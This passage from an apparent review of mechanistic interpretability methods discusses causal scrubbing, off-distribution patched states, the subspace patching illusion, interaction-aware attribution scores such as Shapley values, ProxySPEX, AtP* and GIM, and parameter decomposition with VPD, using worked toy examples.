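5. Run the rest of the network on this mixture and compare its performance with normal.

If the hypothesis is right, performance should survive. Because all the replacements happen together, the test covers interactions that one-at-a-time ablation would miss.

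In the first results, a three-claim hypothesis about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance recovered 72% of the model's performance. Leaving out one of the claims raised this to 84% or 88%, depending on the claim. A simple account of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern, recovered only 35%, but allowing information to flow through more pathways raised this to 86%. A higher score can therefore mean that a hypothesis is better or just that it is less specific, since a hypothesis that rules out no pathway and permits no swaps would score 100%.

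Causal scrubbing can also accept a wrong hypothesis. As with the faithfulness ratio, leaving harmful components such as the negative name movers out of the hypothesis can raise the score. The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, because it permits the same swaps for both.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that this was still the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but that the group had abandoned interpretability work because of the negative results. Shlegeris suspects that one reason few others adopted it is that it makes explanations look bad. In a comment a few months after publication, the team was more doubtful about the scores themselves and described confusion about how to interpret them.

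Some of that confusion may come from the mixed states. The test of the final hypothesis for the parentheses model combined activations from up to 51 inputs in one run. If performance drops, the hypothesis may be wrong, or the network may be unable to process the mixture correctly.

### States that no ordinary input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that even replacing one natural value with another can produce an unnatural state. Suppose the states that a network reaches on one class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Take two of them, $c + u$ and $c + v$, and patch the first coordinate of the first into the second. The result is

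$$\hat{h} = c + (u_1, v_2), \qquad \|\hat{h} - c\|^2 = u_1^2 + v_2^2$$

If $u = (r, 0)$ and $v = (0, r)$, both states are on the edge of the disc, but the patched state is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center, about 41% beyond the edge. Some patches must leave the natural range for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, where the range of one coordinate doesn't depend on the others. The proof doesn't show how many patches do this. Two states halfway out along the same axes would give a patched state well inside the disc.

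Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods: shifting a state by the average difference between two classes, replacing it with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a rotation of the activation space so that swapping the values along chosen directions changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. They compared states using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. With all three methods, the altered states differed from the natural ones by more than the natural states differed among themselves.

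The three methods can still be valid, because some divergence is harmless. If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$ and $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so adding $v$ changes nothing downstream. Divergence can also be harmless when the network uses only part of a value, such as its sign. Grant and colleagues stress that whether divergence is harmless depends on the claim, since a change that has no effect on the final output may still alter an intermediate layer that someone wants to explain.

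They call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning one that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a small network has three units, and a positive total means "class A". Natural class A inputs activate only the first or second unit, and class B inputs activate none. Shifting a class B state by the average difference between the classes changes the answer to A. But for one of the two kinds of class B input, the change comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural input activates. In that case, the new answer matches the experimenter's hypothesis but is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

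A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same patched state gives class A in most contexts but an unrelated class C when a context value exceeds 0.75, so an experimenter who tested only low values would miss the switch. On natural states, the switch would require a value above 1.

A proposed remedy is to add a training penalty to methods such as DAS. The penalty pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended combination of features. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence between patched and natural states without lowering the method's accuracy. On synthetic data, the penalty cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to classes left out of training.

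The penalty reduces harmful and harmless divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling them apart. The evidence for better transfer comes only from synthetic data. An average of natural states can also be unnatural. In their three-unit network, the two natural class A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), activates no unit, so a penalty that pulled patched states towards it would pull them towards a state the network wouldn't classify as A.

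### The subspace patching illusion

The problem becomes sharper when researchers patch one direction within a component and leave the rest alone. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the amounts of $v$ in a component's activations on prompts $A$ and $B$, patching from $A$ into $B$ gives

$$\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \text{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the output as predicted even if the network doesn't use $v$ to represent the feature. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and later layers read only the second. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect, and the second could affect the output but is 0 on both:

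- On prompt $A$ the activation is $(1, 0)$.
- On prompt $B$ it is $(-1, 0)$.

Patching the whole activation, or either coordinate alone, doesn't change the output, because the second coordinate stays at 0. Patching along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ does change it. In this case $p_A - p_B = \sqrt{2}$, so the patched activation is $(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$. The output changes because the difference in the disconnected first coordinate has moved the dormant second coordinate from 0 to 1.

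In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names in IOI, although that layer contributes very little to the task. MLP layers are especially prone to such misleading results because they have more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so many directions among the neurons have no effect on the layer's output. A similar mechanism may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that doesn't appear to store it. Makelov and colleagues don't reject DAS altogether, and they also used it to find a direction that does carry name positions, whose role they confirmed with further experiments on the mechanism.

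Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can include intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

A second small example shows how the definition could classify a sound explanation as an illusion. Suppose the two coordinates store separate features, and later layers read their sum. The activation is $(1, 0)$ on prompt $A$ and $(0, 1)$ on prompt $B$, so the sum is 1 on both and patching the whole activation has no effect. Patching only the first feature from $A$ into $B$ gives $(1, 1)$ and raises the sum to 2. The direction $(1, 0)$ is an obvious way to describe the first feature. But it is an equal mix of $(1, -1)$, which doesn't affect the sum, and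 $(1, 1)$, along which both prompts have the same value, so the definition counts it as an illusion.

The second example is essentially the first one rotated by 45 degrees, so the geometry of two prompts isn't enough to tell which description is right. Knowing whether the patched state occurs on other inputs would help. If the two features in the second example vary independently, $(1, 1)$ is an ordinary state and the patch is informative. In the first example, $(0, 1)$ is an artefact if nothing ever activates the dormant coordinate. Makelov and colleagues accept that a component could contain two real signals that normally cancel, but they consider this unlikely because their results would then imply such a pair in nearly every MLP layer that lies between two components that pass a feature along.

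### What to decide before running the experiment

Researchers should choose the replacement value to match the claim they are testing. Zero ablation suits a claim about everything a component contributes, including the general tendency to output a name in IOI. Mean ablation and resampling suit a claim about how the model chooses the right name once it is going to output one. Given results like those in Circuit Condensation, a study that ablates most of the model should report results for at least two replacement values.

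The corrupted prompt determines which information the test can detect, and its distance from the clean prompt affects how large the interactions are. The direction of patching affects the result for whole circuits as well as single components. Restoring a circuit's clean values in a corrupted run lets clean information spread to later components outside the circuit, which may then help restore the behaviour. Corrupting everything outside the circuit in a clean run prevents this spread.

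Trying many circuit sizes and reporting the best one makes the circuit more likely to pass. It is safer to fix the size in advance or report results for the whole range, as Li and Subramani do for circuits containing between 1% and 30% of the components.

Controls must be chosen with the same care, because removing any large part of a network does some damage. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set containing the same numbers of heads and MLP layers. With one of their two discovery methods, ablating the task's own circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating the random set did, by an average of 56% of the model's normal accuracy. The circuits therefore looked important compared with random sets, but ablating a circuit for a different task did almost as much harm, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points.

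A control matched for size can therefore be too easy to beat. A stricter control would do about as much overall damage as the intervention being tested. The conditional co-ablation experiments did this by matching wrong primary sets to the name movers. If the outcome is task accuracy, the experimenter would have to match the damage on another measure, such as the model's loss on unrelated text.

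## Attribution scores that take interactions into account

Even with a suitable replacement value and a fair control, researchers have to divide credit among components whose combined effect isn't the sum of their individual effects. An attribution score measures how much a component contributes to a behaviour. The simplest kind comes from a but-for test, in which researchers ablate the component and check whether the behaviour still occurs. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces this test to the philosopher David Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation and explains how the test misses overlapping causes.

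### Overdetermination and preemption

In a case of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so it would still have broken if one of them had not thrown. Neither throw therefore counts as a cause under the but-for test. In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. Billy's rock does nothing, although it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed.

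Mueller treats the backup heads for indirect object identification (IOI) as a case of preemption, and argues that ordinary ablation finds the first cause and misses only the backup. That holds only if the backup makes up for part of the first cause's effect. If it makes up for all of it, ablating the first cause doesn't change the behaviour, and the but-for test again identifies neither as a cause.

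Conditional co-ablation (CoAx) can find backups once researchers know the primary components. But when a behavior is overdetermined, ablating one component at a time may not identify any component to start from. Mueller suggests searching over sets of components, with greedy search as a compromise when there are too many sets to test. Another suggestion is to inject high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones, which can reveal redundant components in the same way as denoising.

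It is less clear how often this matters. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when an output has several causes, their effects usually add, so each has a measurable effect. Still, the omissions may not be random, because single ablations will tend to miss any kinds of information that a model encodes more redundantly than others.

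### The Shapley value

Instead of testing a component in one context, researchers can average its effect over many. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this for players who earn a joint payoff. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ components and $v(S)$ the behaviour when only the components in $S$ are intact. Component $i$ then receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

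This is equivalent to ablating all the components, restoring them one at a time in a random order, and averaging the change from restoring $i$ over all such orders. The values always sum to the difference between the intact model and the fully ablated one.

Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable sources of some information and $C$ reads it. The logit difference is 6 if $C$ and at least one of the sources are intact, and 0 otherwise. The components can be restored in six orders. $A$ raises the logit difference only in the order $C, A, B$, so its Shapley value is $6/6 = 1$, and $B$'s is the same. $C$ raises it whenever a source comes before $C$, which happens in four orders, so its value is 4.

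The Shapley value gives the sources $A$ and $B$ some credit, whereas ablating either one in the intact model gives it a score of 0. But a network that adds 1 from $A$, 1 from $B$ and 4 from $C$ has the same three Shapley values. Ablating both $A$ and $B$ lowers the output by 2 in that network and by the full 6 in the original.

Exact Shapley values require computing $v$ for all $2^n$ combinations, which is manageable only for small sets. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) applies them to the three inputs of one attention head: the query and key, which determine where it attends, and the value, which determines what it copies. Each input can be clean or corrupted, so there are only eight combinations. *All for 1-Bit* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide how much to compress each layer, points out that testing layers in isolation would be enough if a layer's contribution were the same in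 every context.

### Interaction indices

A Shapley interaction index scores pairs. For components $i$ and $j$ in a context $S$, the interaction is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

and the index is a weighted average over contexts:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

With three components there are two contexts, each with weight ½:

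| Pair | Interaction with the third ablated | Interaction with the third intact | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| $A$ and $C$ | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| $B$ and $C$ | 6 | 0 | 3 |

A negative index means that the components are redundant, and a positive one means that they work together. (The cross-interaction xINT has the opposite sign because it measures damage.) In the additive network, all three indices are zero, so the index distinguishes two networks that the Shapley values can't. It still doesn't show that $A$ and $B$ are redundant only when $C$ is intact.

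Averaging over contexts can also assign a nonzero score to pairs that have no pairwise effect. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* proves this for a function of three random bits that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing one or two bits doesn't help predict the output, but knowing all three reduces the expected squared error from ½ to 0. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair a score of magnitude ¼. The related Shapley-Taylor index gives every pair 0 if the calculation includes triples, but a third of the three-way effect if it stops at pairs. A pairwise score can therefore depend on the highest interaction order the analyst includes.

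The proposed alternative gives each component three scores, based on how much the component improves predictions in different contexts. Unique value is the gain in the least favourable context. Redundancy is the gain when the component is present alone minus its unique value, and synergy is the gain in the most favourable context minus the gain when the component is present alone.

In tests on ten IOI heads, the name mover L10H0 had a standalone gain of −0.24 but a synergy of 1.02. Another name mover, L9H9, had a standalone gain of −0.05 and a synergy of 0.59. A ranking by standalone gain would have put both near the bottom.

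Three numbers per component can lose information too. In the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$, every component gets a unique value of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 6, although $B$ can replace $A$ and nothing can replace $C$. The method's separate scores for pairs do show this difference, with $A$ and $B$ redundant and each of them synergistic with $C$.

### Decomposing a function with GCPD and GWPD

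The expansion of joint ablation effects into single effects and cross-interactions compares each prompt with a chosen corrupted one. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, use a whole reference distribution instead. Their generalised Wick product decomposition (GWPD) splits a function's value on one input into an average, a contribution from each argument, and interactions. For two arguments with values $x_0$ and $y_0$, it is

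$$f(x_0, y_0) = \mathbb{E}[f(X,Y)] + c_x + c_y + \omega_{xy}$$

Here $c_x$ is the average of $f$ with $x$ fixed at $x_0$ and $y$ resampled, minus its average with both resampled independently. The term $c_y$ is the equivalent for $y$, and $\omega_{xy}$ is whatever remains. If $f$ is the product $xy$, the interaction is

$$\omega_{xy} = (x_0 - \mathbb{E}[X])(y_0 - \mathbb{E}[Y]) - \text{Cov}(X,Y)$$

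Suppose each argument is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and both are 2 on the input of interest, so the product is 4. If the arguments are independent, the decomposition is $4 = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1$, with an interaction of 1. If they are always equal, the average product rises to 2 and the decomposition is $4 = 2 + 1 + 1 + 0$. The function and the input are the same, but the interaction is now 0 because the reference distribution already accounts for the two values occurring together.

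The generalised cumulant product decomposition (GCPD) does the same for a function's average. With two arguments, the interaction is the average of $f$ on real pairs minus its average when the two arguments are resampled independently. When $f$ is the product of its arguments, this is their covariance, which is 0 in the independent case and 1 in the other.

In a post that explains the decompositions informally, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris stress that researchers who don't measure interactions are assuming the interactions are zero. As a quick check, they suggest comparing the effect of a joint ablation with the sum of the effects of single ablations, although this can miss interactions that cancel each other out. The full decompositions grow quickly with the number of arguments. GWPD has a term for every subset of the arguments, and GCPD has a term for every way of dividing them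 into groups, which makes 5 terms for three arguments and 15 for four.

### ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, make larger sets affordable by assuming that most interactions are negligible. An earlier method, SPEX, used this sparsity to find interactions of up to five among 100 features, but needed about 20,000 runs of the model. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many for equally good predictions. It works as follows:

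1. Keep a random subset of the features, ablate the rest, and record the model's output. Repeat thousands of times.
2. Train gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the output from the list of features kept.
3. Convert the trees exactly into a sum of interaction terms.
4. Keep the largest terms and, if it improves predictions, refit their sizes to the recorded outputs.

The terms are Fourier coefficients $F(T)$, defined by

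$$f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

Each coefficient measures how the output depends on whether an odd or even number of the features in $T$ are present. Other scores can be computed from these coefficients. For example, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is $-2\sum F(T)/|T|$ over the odd-sized sets that contain $i$. In the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$, $F(\{A\}) = -0.75$ and $F(\{A,B,C\}) = 0.75$, so $\phi_A = -2(-0.75 + 0.25) = 1$, as before.

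This efficiency relies on a hierarchy in which a large interaction among several features usually comes with large terms for subsets of those features. Decision trees learn such functions efficiently because they add one feature at a time. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, Butler and colleagues found that when they removed one feature from a top interaction, an average of more than 80% of the resulting subsets were also among the top interactions. About 200 coefficients were enough to predict the outputs well.

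They then applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, taking three consecutive layers at a time, or 96 heads. They measured accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. For each group of layers, they drew 5,000 random subsets of heads, zero-ablated the heads outside each subset, and scaled up the remaining heads in each layer to compensate. This took about 2.5 hours on one H100 processor. They used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep, and tested the choice on the other 111 questions. At every level of pruning, in early, middle and late layers, the heads chosen this way did better than those chosen by a linear model with one score per head, and better than the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions within a layer accounted for more of the fitted function in later layers.

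The results are good evidence that interaction terms help choose which heads to prune, but weaker evidence about the mechanism. With 111 test questions, one answer changes accuracy by almost a percentage point. The random subsets keep about half the heads, so the terms describe a heavily damaged model. Also, the tests of hierarchy used words and image patches, not heads.

Simple redundancy fits the hierarchy assumption because, if any one of three heads suffices, the Fourier terms for single heads and pairs are as large as the term for the triple. The three-bit function above violates the assumption, since its only non-constant term is the one for the triple. Redundancy among many heads creates a sampling problem. If any one of ten heads suffices, only about five of 5,000 random subsets would exclude all ten heads.

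### Gradient methods: AtP\* and GIM

Thousands of runs are too many when the components are individual neurons at individual token positions. In DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion of them. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates the effect of patching each one from a gradient:

$$\hat{I} = \big(M(a') - M(a)\big)^\top \frac{\partial Y}{\partial M}$$

Here $M(a)$ and $M(a')$ are the component's clean and corrupted values, and the gradient comes from the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component at once. The method needs little compute because it assumes the output changes linearly as the component moves from one value to the other.

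*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways this assumption hides important components. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, the softmax is nearly flat, so the gradient is small even if a full patch would change where the head attends. Also, when a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the estimated total far too small.

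The improved version, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses gradients only for the computation after that. It then blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates, which disrupts the cancellation. This requires up to one extra backward pass per layer.

On Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, AtP and AtP\* found the components with the largest effects using much less compute than the alternatives. But both methods still estimate the effect of patching one component in an otherwise clean run, so even a perfectly accurate AtP\* estimate would give both $A$ and $B$ a score of zero. Kramár and colleagues also check for missed components by patching random subsets, but this check assumes that effects approximately add.

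Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, aim at the joint effect instead. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), is motivated by a kind of redundancy within attention heads. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Ablating the attention score of either of the first two makes the softmax move its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1, an effect Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. Ablating both scores moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

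If $s_j$ is the weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, the gradient with respect to the attention score before the softmax is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

This is close to zero when all the heavily weighted positions have similar effects, even if those effects are large. GIM makes three changes to the backward pass:

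- **Softmax.** It computes the gradient as if the attention weights were flatter, using a softmax temperature of 2. With weights of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04 and effects of 1, 1 and 0, the product $s_1 s_3$ that determines the first gradient rises from 0.019 to 0.055.
- **Normalisation.** It holds the normalisation factor constant, so that the gradient doesn't include the amplification of other components.
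- **Products.** It halves gradients where two quantities that depend on the same input multiply each other. If $q = 4x$ and $k = 5x$, changing $x$ from 3 to 0 lowers $qk$ by 180, but the uncorrected gradient estimate is 360.

The modified gradient takes about as much compute as ordinary attribution patching. Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest attention scores together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and the modified gradient estimated the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did. The modified gradient therefore partly captures the overdetermination that Mueller found missing, although the redundancy is between attention scores within one head, not between separate components.

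On a shared benchmark, GIM clearly beat earlier gradient methods on one of two circuit measures and roughly matched them on the other. The softmax correction may contribute little to this result. Edin and colleagues removed one of GIM's three changes at a time in a related task, scoring input tokens by how much the prediction worsens without them. For Llama-3.2 1B on a question-answering dataset, GIM scored 0.69 with all three changes, 0.68 without the softmax correction, 0.45 without the one for products and 0.36 without the one for normalisation. In some other cases, removing the softmax correction improved GIM's score.

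GIM also assumes that an upstream change affects all the interacting attention scores at once, an assumption Edin and colleagues call naive. If the change affects only one score, the correct attribution is the effect of changing that score alone, which GIM will overstate.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, compute attribution scores from a single forward pass, without gradients. They hold every attention weight and neuron activation at its actual value, which turns the network into a linear graph, then trace credit backwards from the output. In Pythia models, their scores for connections predicted ablation damage well, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers. But on IOI, a comparison with matched control prompts showed that components in the first layer received a lot of credit whether or not the prompt contained the task.

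Mueller gives another reason for caution about tracing credit along a chain: each step can depend on the one before it without the last step depending on the first. In the example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

### When greedy selection fails

Greedy selection can fail whether it adds components or removes them. With $A$, $B$ and $C$, a search that starts from the fully ablated model and adds one component at a time has no basis for choosing the first, because no single addition changes the output. A search that removes components from the intact model keeps only one of the two sources, as it does with any OR gate.

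Shapley values don't solve this. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are redundant, so that either one alone or both together give a logit difference of 6, and a third component, $D$, independently adds 2. The Shapley values are 3, 3 and 2, so picking the top two selects $A$ and $B$, which together give 6, when $A$ and $D$ would give 8. Adding components greedily and updating the scores after each choice finds a best pair here. Butler and colleagues search for the best set of heads under their fitted function instead of ranking heads. This works only as well as the function predicts combinations that weren't used to fit it.

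### What to report with a score

In the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$, $A$'s score is 0 if the experimenter ablates it in the intact model and 6 if $C$ is intact and $B$ is already ablated. Its Shapley value is 1, and its Banzhaf value, which weights all four contexts equally, is 1.5. Each score is correct for a different question, so researchers should report which contexts they averaged over and how they weighted them. For ProxySPEX, they should state that a typical context lacks half the heads.

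They should also state the baseline, meaning the replacement value and the prompts or distribution it comes from. The GWPD example shows that changing the distribution alone can remove an interaction.

Finally, they should state the highest order of interaction they estimated and how they treated higher orders, since setting higher-order terms to zero and spreading them over pairs can give different pairwise scores. When scores are estimated, *Mechanist* (2026) recommends reporting the computation required and the approximation error for Shapley-based scores of input features, and the same advice applies to internal components. For ProxySPEX, a useful error measure is how well the fitted function predicts ablations it wasn't trained on.

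## Whether different parts would interact less

Attention heads and MLP layers may be the wrong components to study if their scores depend heavily on other components. A head may perform several functions or share one with other heads. On this view, interactions come from how researchers divide the model, and a better division would remove them.

This is possible in simple cases. Suppose two components write $x$ and $y$ to the residual stream, and a later layer computes $xy$. Removing either component reduces the output to zero, so their effects aren't additive. But the product can also be written as

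$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$$

If the experimenter treats $u = x+y$ and $v = x-y$ as the parts, the effects of removing them add exactly. But other layers read the same stream, and a division that removes interactions from one behaviour can add them to another. For example, $x$ and $y$ don't interact in a layer that computes $x^2$, but $u$ and $v$ do, because $x^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(u^2 + 2uv + v^2)$.

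### Sparse features and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder approximates an internal vector $h$ with a few directions $d_k$ from its dictionary, which leaves an error $e$:

$$h = \sum_k f_k d_k + e$$

Here $f_k$ is the strength of feature $k$. A transcoder applies the same idea to an MLP layer's computation, which it approximates with a wide layer of sparse features. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can write to several later layers.

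An attribution graph connects these features for a single prompt. Researchers replace the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same results on that prompt, then trace how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. The contributions add because the graph is linear, but the model's interactions remain in the quantities the researchers froze to make it linear.

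Suppose an attention head places a weight of 0.8 on an earlier position and copies a value of 5 from it, which contributes 4 to the output. One feature supplies the value, and another raises the weight from 0.1 to 0.8. In the model, removing the value feature lowers the output by 4, removing the weight feature lowers it by 3.5, and removing both lowers it by 4. A graph with the weight fixed at 0.8 attributes the whole contribution to the value feature and none to the weight feature. The total is right, but the graph doesn't show that one feature's effect depends on the other.

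In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs. The graphs don't fully explain where attention heads attend, and the connections between features are noisy unless researchers compute them separately for each prompt.

In the benchmark that Arora and colleagues took from earlier work on sparse feature circuits, each error term counts as a component and joins the circuit if its score is high enough. Keeping the error terms makes the sum exact, but nobody has described what they compute. If a circuit is faithful only with its error terms, part of the mechanism is unexplained, including any interactions within that part.

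### Circuits in the neuron basis

Neurons are the model's own parts, so using them requires no dictionary and leaves no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits became about 100 times smaller when they used the activations of neurons inside the MLP layer instead of the layer's output. The usual objection to neuron circuits is that they are too large, and much of that excess came from measuring the output.

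Changing the attribution score closed the remaining gap with sparse features. The new method, RelP, holds attention weights, normalisation factors and the neurons' gates at their actual values. Like GIM, it halves gradients at products. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the earlier method.

The circuits in Llama 3.1 8B were tested on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". About 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The neurons were ranked individually but tested together, using the weaker, whole-circuit test of completeness.

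Agreement may also be an easy case that involves little interaction however researchers divide the model. The paired prompts differ in one word, and noising and denoising rank GPT-2 small's attention heads almost identically on this kind of task. The tests of neuron circuits also leave the attention heads active, so they don't show which heads the neurons depend on.

The connections are less compact than the list of neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. In a separate study of questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they traced 257 neurons for one prompt, picked out 23 by hand, and sorted those into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected, but steering the "state" group didn't change its top answer.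 They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Dividing the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed dividing a network's weights instead of its activations, because weights help carry out the computation and activations are its results. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes all of the weights as a sum of simple components, with as few as possible active on any input. Testing every combination of components would take too many runs, so APD scores each one with gradients, keeps the highest-scoring ones and trains them to reproduce the output together. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, with a small error.

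Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes one direction, $U_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is what the pieces leave out. A separate network estimates each piece's importance $g_c$, between 0 and 1, at every token position. During training, VPD multiplies each piece by a mask $m_c$ that can take any value from $g_c$ to 1, and penalises changes in the model's output. Some masks are random, and others come from a search for the most damaging combination. A piece with an importance of 0 must therefore be removable, fully or partly, in any combination with other unimportant pieces.

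This is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose one piece adds 2 to a score and another subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so both would pass as unimportant under the weaker test. But removing either one alone changes the score by 2, so VPD has to mark both as important.

Redundancy is harder for VPD to handle. If either of two pieces is enough to produce the output, VPD can mark one as important and the other as removable, because every permitted combination keeps the one marked important. The criterion doesn't determine which piece to keep, so the result can be as arbitrary as that of a greedy search on an OR gate.

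On average, 205 of about 10,000 active pieces mattered at each token position. The cost is clearest in terms of training compute, measured by how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same prediction loss:

| Pieces kept | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
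| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

For comparison, Braun and colleagues cite a result of 10% for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features. The comparison is rough because the models are very different. VPD also gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods had the same training objectives.

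The pieces did have one advantage over transcoder features, which is that they depend less on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. Increasing the number of available pieces eightfold left the number in use about the same, whereas larger transcoder dictionaries split features into narrower ones.

### What removing everything else can hide

VPD also provides some of the clearest evidence that a circuit can pass a joint ablation test and still omit most of the mechanism. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues searched twice for the pieces behind this prediction. The first search required only that the chosen pieces predict "her" when all the others were absent, and it found six pieces. The second also required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial combinations of the others, and it found 150.

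| Treatment of the other pieces | Six-piece circuit | 150-piece circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them all | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Keep random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Keep the most damaging amounts found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Removing everything outside the six pieces raises the probability well above its normal value, so by that test the six pieces seem to be more than enough. But they don't suppress the pathways that favour other words, and this matters when those pathways are restored. Testing random combinations didn't reveal the problem either.

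A bracket-closing prompt shows the same weakness. Removing the circuit's layer 1 attention outputs from the intact model lowered the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. When everything outside the circuit had already been removed, removing those outputs as well left the probability at about 1.

Braun and colleagues think this problem probably affects most work that finds circuits by learning which parts to keep. The evidence is strongest for methods that train the selection to improve task performance, because that training can favour removals that help the model.

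An adversarial test can also be too strict. The search may combine small, accidental effects of unused pieces into a large disturbance that would never occur normally. This is another way an intervention can put the network in an off-distribution state. Braun and colleagues give a theoretical case in which requiring full robustness would rule out a sensible decomposition, and they don't know how much robustness to require. Their own decomposition has limited robustness. The KL divergence between the masked and original outputs (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160.

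### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small, sparse transformers on Python code instead of looking for better parts in an existing model. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

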